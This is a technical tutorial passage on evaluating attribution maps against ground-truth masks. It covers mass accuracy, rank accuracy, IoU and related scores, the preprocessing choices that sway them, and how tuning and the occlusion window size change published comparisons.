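| IoU, threshold at the mean | Higher | 0.90 | 0.69 | A |
| IoU, top nine pixels | Higher | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |
| Correlation with the object mask | Higher | 0.77 | 0.71 | A |
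| Irrelevant share | Lower | 0.18 | 0.12 | B |
| Wrong-reason score | Lower | 0.25 | 1.00 | A |

Map A would get a perfect result on all eight rows without the one bright pixel on the patch. That pixel is the map's peak, takes the place of an object pixel in the top nine, and holds 18% of the attribution.

Map B scores worse for several unrelated reasons. Its mass accuracy is low because of the haze. The 23 undecided pixels are faint, but together they hold 2.3 of the map's total of 6.5. Subtracting 0.1 from every pixel would raise its mass accuracy to 0.86, above A's, without changing the order of the pixels or the differences between them. The haze doesn't affect rank accuracy, because it is fainter than the object.

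B's results on IoU and the wrong-reason score are due to the threshold. B's four patch pixels have a value of 0.2, just above its mean of 0.181, so they count as highlighted. With a threshold of 0.25, B would highlight only the object. Its IoU would be 1.00 and its wrong-reason score 0, so B would have the better score in both rows.

B has the lower correlation because of its peak on the object. The mask has the same value on all nine object pixels, so a map with a peak at one of them matches it less well. Lowering that peak from 1.0 to 0.3 would raise the correlation from 0.71 to 0.93, even though mass accuracy would drop from 0.52 to 0.47. It is strange for the correlation to improve this way if the network really relies most on that pixel.

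The two scores for the patch rank maps A and B differently because one measures the amount of attribution and the other measures the area it covers. Map A puts slightly more attribution on the patch, but all of it is on one pixel, while map B spreads a smaller amount over all four pixels.

### Split verdicts in published comparisons

Maps from real networks produce similar reversals. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* tested two versions of its method. The plain version traces which units contributed to a class, such as "elephant". The contrastive version subtracts a second map, for "not elephant", and keeps only the positive remainder. On one photograph collection, with the GoogleNet network, the contrastive version hit the object 85.1% of the time in the pointing game, compared with 79.3% for the plain version. A second test used the maps to draw a box around the main object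 in other photographs, and counted an error if the box's IoU with the true box was below 0.5. The contrastive version had an error rate of 57.0% on this test, compared with 38.7% for the plain version.

According to the paper, this happens because the contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object. That is enough to place a peak correctly, but it makes the box too small. The two tests used different photographs, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the photographs alone can't easily explain a gap that reverses by this much.

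A method can also place its peak inside the object while most of its attribution falls outside. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, compared Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that passes only positive signals back through the network, on 752 photographs using VGG16. Grad-CAM scored higher on the pointing game (0.945 to 0.892) but lower on mass accuracy (0.431 to 0.480). They enlarged Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid to the size of the image, so each cell covered about 32 by 32 pixels. Attribution therefore probably spills over the object's edges even when the peak is well inside.

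In *Playing the Network Backward*, a different method came first on each of three scores for the same vision transformer. A modified form of LRP had the highest mass accuracy (0.711). A version that averages over transformed copies of the image scored highest on the top 1,000 pixels (0.836), though its lead over KernelSHAP (0.823) was not statistically significant. KernelSHAP scored highest in the pointing game, partly because of ties.

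The clearest case comes from outside photography. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise 15 kinds of disturbance in simulated recordings of mains voltage. The simulation adds each disturbance itself, so the masks are exact. They averaged the maps from five networks and compared three methods on the seven kinds that were hard to locate:

| Method | Mass accuracy | IoU, top $K$ points |
|---|---|---|
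| Grad-CAM | 0.398 | 0.196 |
| LIME | 0.409 | 0.225 |
| Occlusion | 0.147 | 0.300 |

Occlusion ranks first on one score and last by a wide margin on the other. Its maps resemble map B. Their highest values are in the right place more often than those of the other methods, but most of their attribution is spread over the rest of the recording.

Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they combined the five occlusion maps by taking a value near the lowest of the five at each moment instead of the average. Mass accuracy rose from 0.147 to 0.193, but IoU fell from 0.299 to 0.273. They explain that the networks' maps agree at the core of a disturbance but differ at its start and end. Taking a low value keeps the core and suppresses the edges, which concentrates the attribution. But the top $K$ must still contain $K$ points, so points outside the disturbance replace some of those at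 the edges.

### Scores for text

For text, the features are words or tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), and the mask is a rationale. The ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues uses two scores for this. Token F1 needs a thresholded map. It combines precision $P$, the share of highlighted tokens that annotators marked, with recall $C$, the share of marked tokens that the map highlights:

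$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

The F1 score is the same as the Dice score for images, and it equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$. F1 and IoU therefore always rank two maps in the same order on a single input, but their averages over many inputs can rank the maps differently.

The area under the precision-recall curve avoids choosing a threshold. It lowers the threshold step by step, so that one more token counts as highlighted each time, and tracks how precision changes as recall rises. A common way to calculate it is

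$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_n (C_n - C_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where $P_n$ and $C_n$ are the precision and recall of the top $n$ tokens, and $C_0 = 0$. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a classifier labels the review "The acting is superb but the film is too long" as positive, and annotators mark "acting is superb". The map gives 0.9 to "superb", 0.5 to "long", 0.4 to "acting", 0.2 to "too", 0.1 to "film", 0.05 to the first "is" and 0 to every other word. At a threshold of 0.3, it highlights "superb", "long" and "acting". Two of these are among the three marked words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. At a threshold of 0.6, it highlights only "superb", so precision is 1, recall is one third and F1 is 0.50. The marked words rank first, third and sixth, so the area under the precision-recall curve is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3, or 0.72.

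Annotators usually mark whole phrases, so both scores count "is" as heavily as "superb". A map that ignores grammatical filler therefore loses recall. Rationales that leave out some of the evidence lower precision instead, so precision and recall are worth reporting separately for such rationales.

Neither score distinguishes irrelevant words from words whose relevance is undecided. For a planted word in a text, researchers can use the irrelevant share or the wrong-reason score, calculated over tokens instead of pixels.

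### Choosing a score

The choice depends on what someone wants to know about the map.

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Is the strongest single piece of evidence on the object? | Pointing game, over many images |
| How much of the total attribution is on the object? | Mass accuracy |
| Do the most important pixels lie on the object, regardless of their exact values? | Rank accuracy |
| Could the map serve as an outline of the object? | IoU |
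| Does the map follow a graded mask from several annotators? | Correlation |
| How much of the attribution goes to a known shortcut? | Irrelevant share |
| How much of the shortcut's area would a viewer see highlighted? | Wrong-reason score |
| Do the words shown to a reader match the rationale? | Token F1 |
| Does the map rank rationale words above other words? | Area under the precision-recall curve |

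IoU suits researchers who want to use maps to locate objects, but it is a poorer choice for judging explanations because it rewards maps for covering the whole object. Mass accuracy and rank accuracy are better for judging explanations, and reporting both guards against the most common problem with each. A wide gap between them, as with occlusion in the voltage recordings, suggests that the map's highest values fall on relevant features but many low values are spread over irrelevant ones.

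A study of shortcuts needs at least one score that uses the mask of the irrelevant region. The irrelevant share can miss a large, faint highlight and the wrong-reason score can miss a small, intense one, so they work well as a pair. Whether a low value is good depends on whether the model uses the shortcut.

No score separates methods well when the mask covers nearly everything. For eight of the 15 kinds of disturbance that Chen and colleagues studied, the disturbance filled most of the recording, and almost every method reached an IoU of about 0.997. They reported separate averages without these eight, which made the differences between methods much easier to see. They also left out recordings with no disturbance, because a map can't overlap with an empty mask.

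## Preparing the attribution map before it is scored

Few attribution methods return an array that fits directly over a mask. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the mask has 50,176 values, one per pixel. The gradient has 150,528 values, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and they can be positive or negative. Grad-CAM might return 49 values, none of them negative. Before calculating a score, a researcher has to decide how to treat negative values, how to merge the channels, how to scale the values, whether to apply a threshold, and how to enlarge any map that is too small. Each choice can change the score even when the network and the attribution method stay the same.

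### Negative values

In most methods that produce signed maps, a negative value marks evidence against the class. If a skin-cancer network treats coloured patches as a sign of a benign lesion, a patch lowers the score for "malignant". Suppose a map of the "malignant" score has three pixels, with values of 6 on the lesion, −3 on the patch and 1 on healthy skin.

| Treatment | Lesion | Patch | Skin | Mass accuracy (lesion) | Irrelevant share (patch) |
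|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | 6 | −3 | 1 | 1.50 | −0.75 |
| Set negatives to zero | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Take absolute values | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Rescale so the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0 |

If the signs are kept, the formula no longer reliably gives a share between 0 and 1. Taking absolute values makes the patch look like evidence for "malignant" when the network used it as evidence against. Setting negative values to zero avoids that mistake but removes the patch from the map, even though this network uses it. Absolute values are therefore more useful for finding shortcuts, and positive values for finding what supported the diagnosis. Reporting the positive and negative parts separately serves both purposes.

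The wrong-reason score of Friedrich and colleagues first sets negative attributions to zero, so it would be 0 for this map. In a two-class network, a map of the "benign" score would show the same patch as positive evidence, and the wrong-reason score could then be as high as 1.

For the gradient itself, by contrast, a negative derivative means that making the pixel brighter would lower the class score and making it darker would raise it. The pixel matters just as much whether the derivative is positive or negative, so gradient saliency is usually computed as the absolute value.

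In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) scored only positive attribution. They joined four photographs into a 2 by 2 grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the photograph that showed it. LRP did well even on maps of the input pixels, where the other methods based on backpropagation did poorly. They think LRP probably did well because their version passes relevance back through the convolutional layers only along positive contributions, which suits a score that excludes negative values.

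### Merging the colour channels

Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to turn a pixel's three channel values into one, so they tried ten rules. The table applies the rules to a two-pixel image. The object pixel has channel values of 2, 1 and −4, and the background pixel has 1, 1 and 1.

| Rule | Object pixel | Background pixel | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with a negative total set to zero | 0 | 3 | 0 |
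| Absolute value of the sum | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Sum of absolute values | 7 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Largest absolute value | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Square root of the summed squares | 4.58 | 1.73 | 0.73 |
| Summed squares | 21 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Sum of positive values | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Largest positive value | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Square root of the summed squares, positive values only | 2.24 | 1.73 | 0.56 |
| Summed squares, positive values only | 5 | 3 | 0.63 |

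The same raw output scores from 0 to 0.88, depending on the rule. Under the first two rules, the object pixel's channels largely cancel out, even though that pixel contains the largest single value in the image. The choice of rule can also change the order of the pixels, which affects rank accuracy and the pointing game.

### Rescaling and thresholding

Dividing every value in a map by the map's highest value does not change its mass accuracy, rank accuracy or pointing game result. It matters when researchers apply one fixed threshold to many maps, because the maps then need a common scale.

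Squaring a map's values changes its mass accuracy. If a map has a value of 3 on the one pixel inside the mask and 1 on each of three pixels outside, its mass accuracy is 3/6, or 0.50. Squaring the values raises this to 9/12, or 0.75, and taking fourth powers raises it to 81/84, or 0.96. The order of the pixels stays the same, so rank accuracy and the pointing game don't change. Squaring raises mass accuracy for maps that peak inside the mask and lowers it for maps that peak outside. If the 3 had been outside the mask and the three 1s inside, squaring would have lowered mass accuracy from 0.50 to 0.25.

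The effect of these steps depends on the threshold. Suppose a map has values of 10, 4 and 4 inside the mask and 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0 outside. The mean is 3, so highlighting the pixels above the mean selects only the three in the mask, and the IoU is 1.00. Highlighting those above half the maximum selects only the brightest pixel, and the IoU is 0.33. After squaring, the mean is 18 and only the brightest pixel exceeds it, so the IoU at the mean threshold also falls to 0.33. If the peak in the unsquared map were 7 instead of 10, the IoU would be 1.00 at half the maximum and 0.75 at the mean, because the pixel with a value of 3 would then be above the mean.

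### Enlarging coarse maps

Researchers usually enlarge Grad-CAM's grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next. Suppose one cell has a value of 1, all its neighbours are 0, and the object fills exactly that cell. Copying each cell's value to all the pixels it covers gives a mass accuracy of 1.00. Bilinear interpolation keeps only three quarters of the attribution within the cell's width and three quarters within its height, so mass accuracy falls to 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. Rank accuracy falls less, to about 0.88, because the corners of the object get lower values than some pixels just outside the middle of its edges.

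Rao and colleagues saw this spillover in an experiment where they knew which regions could not matter. They cut connections inside a network so that each photograph in a grid could affect only its own output. Gradient-based methods gave no attribution to the disconnected photographs in maps of the input pixels. In maps from deeper layers, a little attribution crossed the borders between photographs, which they explained as an effect of enlarging the maps.

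Grad-CAM's coarse grid also gives it an advantage, since Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network, where the units already respond to whole objects. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input to the same late layer, the two methods located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. A comparison of Grad-CAM with methods applied to the input pixels therefore reflects differences between layers as well as between methods.

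Blurring alone can raise a map's score. Rao and colleagues smoothed Integrated Gradients maps of the input pixels with a filter 257 pixels wide, and the smoothed maps outscored Grad-CAM on VGG19, a standard image network. Each photograph in the grid was 224 pixels wide, so even a very blurred map could still highlight the right one. The same blur would spread the attribution for a small coloured patch over much of the image.

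Blurring works partly because neighbouring positive and negative values cancel, so it has to be done before negative values are removed. Suppose the object pixels are 3, −1, 3 and −1 and the background pixels are 2, −2, 2 and −2. Setting negatives to zero gives a mass accuracy of 6/10, or 0.60, and averaging neighbouring pairs afterwards doesn't change it. Averaging the pairs first gives 1 and 1 on the object and 0 and 0 on the background, for a mass accuracy of 1.00. The benefit also depends on the network. Smoothing Gradient×Input helped on VGG19 but didn't systematically improve results when the network had batch normalisation, a common layer that recentres the signals passing through it.

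Masks sometimes need resizing too. Arras and colleagues shrank theirs from 320 by 480 pixels to 128 by 128 and counted every pixel with a non-zero value as part of the object, to include the blurred edges. This makes objects slightly larger, so a map that highlights an object's outline will score better. For example, a 12-by-12-pixel square that gains one pixel on each side grows by 36% in area. For a set of everyday photographs, *Playing the Network Backward* instead gave each pixel the value of the nearest one in the original mask, which doesn't add a border.

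### Settings in toolkits and recent papers

Quantus, an open-source Python library for testing attribution maps, leaves most of these choices to the user, and two publications that use it made opposite choices about signs. Hedström (2024), in a tutorial on the library, kept the signs for the pointing game, rank accuracy and mass accuracy, and divided each map by its maximum. In its 2026 experiments, *Playing the Network Backward* took absolute values for its versions of all three scores. In the example of the lesion and the patch, keeping the signs gives a mass accuracy of 1.50, and taking absolute values gives 0.60.

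The library's defaults also vary between tests. In the settings Hedström printed, a test of how concentrated a map is takes absolute values by default, while a test that deletes the highest-valued pixels first keeps the signs. Anyone who runs several tests with default settings may therefore be scoring different versions of the same map.

Researchers also differ in how they combine colour channels. The Quantus function that produces maps can sum the channels, whereas *Playing the Network Backward* used the largest absolute value across them for gradient saliency. For the object pixel with channel values of 2, 1 and −4, the sum is −1 and the largest absolute value is 4.

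### The CLEVR-XAI comparison

The most thorough test of these choices is Arras and colleagues' comparison on CLEVR-XAI, their set of questions about rendered scenes. They trained a Relation Network, a model that answers questions about pictures. Four convolutional layers encode the image, and a recurrent network encodes the question. The model then processes every pair of image positions together with the question, adds up the results and picks one of 28 answers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

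For these questions, Arras and colleagues scored the maps against the single-object masks and left out questions the network answered wrongly, since it had sometimes used a different object. They tried several variants of each attribution method with all ten rules for merging channels, except for Grad-CAM, which has no channels to merge. For each method, they reported the variant and rule with the highest average score, choosing separately for mass accuracy and rank accuracy. They did not test occlusion, so their results can't be used to compare it with gradient saliency.

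| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

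Excitation Backprop is equivalent to one setting of LRP. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, and Deconvnet is closely related to Guided Backpropagation. VarGrad uses the variance of the noisy gradients, where SmoothGrad uses their average. The average object covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so a uniform map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03.

The differences between methods are large, but so is the variation between questions. The standard deviation of mass accuracy was 0.35 for gradient saliency and 0.17 for LRP. On some questions gradient saliency put nearly all its attribution on the right object, and on others almost none.

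Mass accuracy also depends heavily on squaring. Summing squares, with or without the negative values, was generally the best way to merge the channels. For gradient saliency, the best variant had already squared each derivative before the channels were merged, so its score of 0.49 comes from a map of fourth powers. The map people usually look at would have scored no higher, and probably lower. Squaring has less influence on rank accuracy, for which taking the largest absolute value was the best rule for every method that needed its channels merged.

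Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a baseline image of the average colour but only 0.27 with the black baseline that its inventors used. The scenes have a grey background, which probably explains much of the gap. The method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a background pixel with a brightness of 0.5 and an averaged gradient of 0.2 receives an attribution of 0.10 with a black baseline and zero with a baseline of 0.5. A grey baseline therefore removes attribution from the background almost regardless of what the network does there. Arras and colleagues likewise expect that Gradient×Input would have scored higher if they had shifted the pixel values to average zero.

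SmoothGrad did best with 300 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.05. Its inventors recommend about 50 copies and a noise level of 0.10 to 0.20. With at most 100 copies and a noise level of at least 0.10, it would have lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy and 0.08 in rank accuracy, and scored barely above gradient saliency.

Grad-CAM scores low partly because its cells are large relative to the objects. The last convolutional layer of this network is a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers about 330 pixels, not much less than the average object. Arras and colleagues also attribute the low scores to the way Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole layer. They excluded the questions for which its map was blank. Grad-CAM does much better on ordinary photographs, where objects usually fill more of the frame. *Playing the Network Backward* reports a mass accuracy of 0.664 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50,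 another common image network, compared with 0.481 for gradient saliency.

The network might not rely mainly on the object in the question, which would weaken the comparison. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from that object. LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.87, and Integrated Gradients' fell from 0.71 to 0.70. If the network had often relied on other parts of the scene for the remaining questions, the colour questions should have produced a clearer improvement.

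### Tuning on the scoring masks

Using the same masks to choose each method's settings and to compute its final score favours methods with many settings. SmoothGrad had five noise levels, four options for the number of copies and four variants of the formula. With the ten rules for merging channels, that makes 800 combinations, compared with 20 for gradient saliency and three for Grad-CAM. With almost 40,000 questions, chance has little effect on which combination scores best, but that combination may still suit these grey scenes better than other images.

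Arras and colleagues acknowledge that people who use attribution methods normally have no such score to tune against. They allowed tuning because they wanted to compare the methods thoroughly, and they add that an ideal method would have nothing to tune. Tuning is a reasonable way to find out how well a method can do, but it makes low scores more informative than high ones. Deconvnet's 0.18 is hard to attribute to poorly chosen settings, whereas a user could get LRP's 0.85 only by already knowing which rules to pick. One standard LRP rule performed very poorly when Arras and colleagues applied it to every layer, and Rao and colleagues also found that LRP's scores depend strongly on its settings.

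The complex questions offer a partial check because Arras and colleagues reused the settings they had chosen on the simple questions. With the narrowest mask, mass accuracy was 0.82 for LRP, 0.67 for Integrated Gradients, 0.49 for SmoothGrad and 0.45 for gradient saliency. These four methods ranked in the same order as on the simple questions, but SmoothGrad's lead over gradient saliency shrank from 0.11 to 0.04. Tuning may not be the only reason for the smaller lead, since the complex questions typically involve two objects instead of one.

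Unequal tuning is still an issue in 2026. *Playing the Network Backward* improved on earlier practice by choosing settings on separate images, but on its vision transformer it tried 672 configurations of its own main method, four of Integrated Gradients and three of SmoothGrad. The Integrated Gradients configurations all used a black baseline, and the SmoothGrad ones all used a noise level of at least 0.10, so the settings that had worked best on CLEVR-XAI were not tried. Tuning raised the score of the paper's own method from 0.509, slightly below SmoothGrad's 0.517, to 0.711.

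Tuning the maps to match the masks made them follow the outlines of the objects more closely, but it also made them worse at identifying the pixels that affected the prediction. The same paper tested this by deleting the highest-valued pixels first and measuring the class score that remained. A lower result means that the map identified pixels the network depended on. The result was 6.97 at the default settings and 7.48 at the settings chosen to match the masks.

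## How the occlusion window size changes the score

The size of the occlusion window has a particularly large effect on overlap scores. A large window spreads attribution from the object onto its surroundings, and a small one may leave the prediction unchanged. Both can lower a score even when the model uses only the object. An example with four pixels shows why.

### The algorithm

Besides the window size, occlusion needs a stride, which is how far the window moves between positions, and a fill value for the covered pixels. A common version has four steps:

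1. Run the model on the complete input and record the class score.
2. Place the window at its first position, replace the pixels under it with the fill value, run the model again and record how far the score falls.
3. Move the window by one stride and repeat step 2 until it has passed over the whole input.
4. Give each pixel the average of the drops from all the windows that covered it.

If $W_i$ is the set of window positions that cover pixel $i$, and it contains $|W_i|$ positions, the fourth step is

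$$a_i = \frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{w \in W_i}\left[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus w})\right]$$

*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) averages in this way, with a window of 5 by 5 pixels and a stride of 1, so each pixel away from the border gets the average of 25 drops.

Other implementations skip the averaging and assign each drop to the pixel at the window's centre. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, did this with a stride of 3 and enlarged the grid to the size of the image. On an image 224 pixels wide and high, a 5-pixel window with that stride has 74 × 74 positions, so one map takes 5,476 runs of the model. A stride of 1 would take 48,400 runs, whereas gradient saliency needs one forward and one backward pass.

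### When every pixel adds evidence

For example, suppose the input is a long row of pixels, and the relevant region is four neighbouring pixels far from both ends, each with a value of 1. The model's output is the sum of only these four pixels, which is 4. The fill value is 0 and the stride is 1.

Covering $k$ of the four pixels lowers the output by $k$. As a window of 3 slides across the region, the successive drops are 1, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The first relevant pixel lies under the first three of these windows, so its attribution is (1 + 2 + 3)/3, or 2. The pixel just outside the region lies under two of them and under one window that misses the region, so it gets (0 + 1 + 2)/3, or 1. The full map is

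0.33, 1.00, **2.00, 2.67, 2.67, 2.00**, 1.00, 0.33

with the relevant pixels in bold. They hold 9.33 of a total of 12, for a mass accuracy of 0.78.

The same reasoning works for a window of any width $w$. Each of the four relevant pixels lies under $w$ windows and adds 1 to each window's drop, so the drops add up to $4w$. Averaging divides each drop equally among the $w$ pixels of its window, so the map's total is also $4w$.

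To find how much of this stays inside the region, consider two pixels a distance $d$ apart. There are $w - d$ windows that cover both, so a relevant pixel contributes $(w-d)/w$ to the attribution of the other. Pairing each relevant pixel with each of the four, itself included, gives 4 pairs at distance 0, 6 at distance 1, 4 at distance 2 and 2 at distance 3. For windows of 3 or more, the attribution inside the region is therefore

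$$\frac{4w + 6(w-1) + 4(w-2) + 2(w-3)}{w} = 16 - \frac{20}{w}$$

and dividing by $4w$ gives

$$\text{Mass accuracy} = \frac{4}{w} - \frac{5}{w^2}$$

A window of 1 gives a value of 1 to each relevant pixel and 0 to the rest.

| Window | Attribution on the region | Total attribution | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9.33 | 12 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 12 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 13.78 | 36 | 0.38 |

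Rank accuracy is 1 in every row, because the four relevant pixels always have the highest values. The gradient is 1 on each relevant pixel and 0 elsewhere, so the gradient map has a mass accuracy of 1.00. Gradient saliency therefore scores higher than occlusion on mass accuracy for every window wider than one pixel, although the model and the evidence are the same throughout.

The spill also affects scores for an irrelevant region. Suppose the row has 20 pixels, with the relevant region in the middle, and annotators mark the two pixels to its right as irrelevant. The model ignores these two pixels, but a window of 3 puts 11% of the attribution on them, and a window of 5 puts 16%. If the threshold is the map's mean, the wrong-reason score is 0 for a window of 1, 0.5 for a window of 3 and 1 for a window of 5. A researcher who saw the score of 1 could wrongly conclude that the model relies entirely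 on a shortcut.

Mass accuracy falls more for images than for rows because attribution spills along two dimensions. If the model sums the pixels of a square object and the window is also square, the mass accuracy is the square of the one-dimensional value. For a large object, it is about 0.69 when the window is half as wide as the object, 0.44 when the widths are equal, and 0.17 when the window is twice as wide.

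Assigning each drop to the centre pixel reduces the spill but doesn't remove it. In the row of pixels, windows of 3, 5 and 9 then give mass accuracies of 0.83, 0.70 and 0.44. The window of 9 also produces a tie, since six neighbouring centres all give the maximum drop of 4. Two of the six lie outside the region, so rank accuracy can range from 0.50 to 1.00 depending on how the tie is broken.

### When the evidence is redundant

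Now let the output be min(1, sum), so that any one of the four pixels is enough for the full score. The sum is 4, so the output is 1. A tiny change to any pixel leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is zero at every pixel.

Occlusion lowers the output only if a window covers all four pixels. Windows of 1, 2 and 3 cannot, so their maps are blank too, and mass accuracy is undefined. For $w \geq 4$, exactly $w - 3$ positions cover the whole region, and each produces a drop of 1. Every relevant pixel lies under all of these windows and gets $(w-3)/w$. The map's total is $w - 3$, which gives

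$$\text{Mass accuracy} = \frac{4(w-3)/w}{w-3} = \frac{4}{w}$$

| Window | Output is the sum | Output is min(1, sum) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Blank map |
| 3 | 0.78 | Blank map |
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The best window size is 1 for the first model and 4 for the second, although the input and the mask are identical. Large windows assign attribution to irrelevant pixels, while small windows miss redundant evidence. The best compromise depends on how the model combines its evidence, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

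Redundant evidence is even harder to locate by occlusion when it is in separate places. Suppose that the four pixels form two pairs with ten irrelevant pixels between them. A window must then be at least 14 pixels wide to lower the output, so mass accuracy can't exceed 4/14, or 0.29. At that width, all 14 pixels have the same value, so rank accuracy depends entirely on how the software breaks ties. A photograph with two coloured patches would cause the same trouble if either patch were enough for a "benign" prediction.

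### Interactions inside the window

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, proved a general version of this result for smooth models. They expanded the model's output as a Taylor series, which writes the effect of a change as a sum of terms. Some terms involve one pixel, and others, the interaction terms, involve several pixels at once. Let $u_i$ be the pixel's value minus the fill value. Up to second order, the drop for a window $w$ is

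$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus w}) \approx \sum_{i \in w}\left(f_i u_i - \tfrac{1}{2} f_{ii} u_i^2\right) - \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in w}} f_{ij}\, u_i u_j$$

where $f_i$ is the derivative with respect to pixel $i$, and $f_{ii}$ and $f_{ij}$ are second derivatives. With a one-pixel window the last sum disappears, so single-pixel occlusion contains no interaction terms. A larger window adds all the interactions among the pixels it covers, and every pixel in the window receives the whole amount.

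A smooth model of redundancy is $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either input alone goes to 0, so single-pixel occlusion gives both inputs an attribution of 0. Covering both lowers the output by 1, and this drop comes entirely from the interaction term. The opposite happens with $f = x_1 x_2$, which is 0 if either input is 0. At (1, 1), covering either input lowers the output by 1, so the two single-pixel attributions add up to 2, but covering both also lowers the output by only 1.

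In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) measured what single-pixel occlusion misses. They set random groups of $n$ features to zero and correlated the drop in the output with the sum of the attributions a method gave those features. For each input they drew 100 groups of each size, up to about 80% of the features, and averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs from each dataset. The models classified digits, photographs and film reviews.

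For single-pixel occlusion, the correlation is perfect at $n = 1$, because the attribution is by definition the drop from removing that feature, but it fell steadily as the groups grew. Ancona and colleagues concluded that single-pixel occlusion is better at finding the few most important features, while Integrated Gradients is better at capturing the effect of many features together.

In an image of a handwritten zero, Integrated Gradients gave high attribution to the empty middle of the digit, and single-pixel occlusion did not. When Ancona and colleagues removed the highest-valued pixels first, the occlusion ranking lowered the output faster at the start, but Integrated Gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels. The network used many of the middle pixels together to recognise the zero, though no single one mattered much. Scoring against a mask of the pen stroke would have penalised Integrated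 Gradients for highlighting these pixels.

The gap closes when a model is nearly linear. On film reviews, a shallow network treated each word almost independently, and occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the other methods compared gave practically the same attributions.

### Measurements on photographs

Bansal and colleagues tested windows of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels, a range that covers the sizes used in earlier work. They began with two artificial images of a tennis ball on a black background, each 224 pixels wide. For a ball 84 pixels across, the maps were blank with windows of 5, 17 and 29 pixels. For a ball 19 pixels across, the highlighted square grew with the window and became larger than the ball, because a larger window touches the ball from more positions. A 53-pixel window touches a 19-pixel ball at 71 consecutive positions and covers its full width at 35 of them, so the highlighted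 square can be several times as wide as the ball.

Real photographs also produced blank maps. Even the 53-pixel window barely changed the prediction for a picture in which a white fence filled much of the frame.

They then ran all five windows on 1,735 ImageNet photographs with four networks: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a version of each trained to resist small adversarial changes. Their measures included structural similarity, which compares each map with the one from the 29-pixel window and is 1 for identical maps, and localisation error, which measures how badly a map locates the main object. For each photograph, they took the mean and standard deviation of the localisation error across the windows, then averaged both over all photographs.

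| Network | Similarity to the 29-pixel map | Localisation error, mean | Localisation error, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The standard deviations are more than half as large as the means. In the same paper, adversarial training made gradient maps much more stable but had little effect on the stability of occlusion maps. Bansal and colleagues suggest that such training protects a network against changes to individual pixels, but not against the loss of a whole patch.

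Changing the occlusion window by even one pixel affected the localisation error. Maps made with windows of 52, 53 and 54 pixels looked nearly identical (a similarity of 0.92 for GoogLeNet and 0.96 for ResNet-50), yet the standard deviation of the localisation error was 0.09 for GoogLeNet and 0.12 for ResNet-50. If each photograph is scored as right or wrong, as in the standard ImageNet localisation test, deviations of this size mean that the result changed for roughly a fifth of the photographs. A dataset average hides most of this variation because some maps improve while others get worse.

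Part of the effect may come from how the maps were built. With a window of 53 pixels and a stride of 3, the window has 58 positions across the image, spanning about 174 pixels. Enlarging that grid to 224 pixels without adding a margin stretches it by nearly 30% and pushes highlights away from the centre of the image. With a window of 5, the stretch is only about 1%. Padding the image before occlusion or averaging over all the windows that cover a pixel avoids this.

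Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) padded their images in *Grad-CAM* and tried square windows 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide on a photograph of a cat and a dog. They chose 35 pixels as "a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance". In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, these windows cover between 0.2% and 16% of the area, and the 35-pixel window covers 2.4%. Appearance is a weak basis for choosing the size, since a smooth map can still have most of its attribution in the wrong place.

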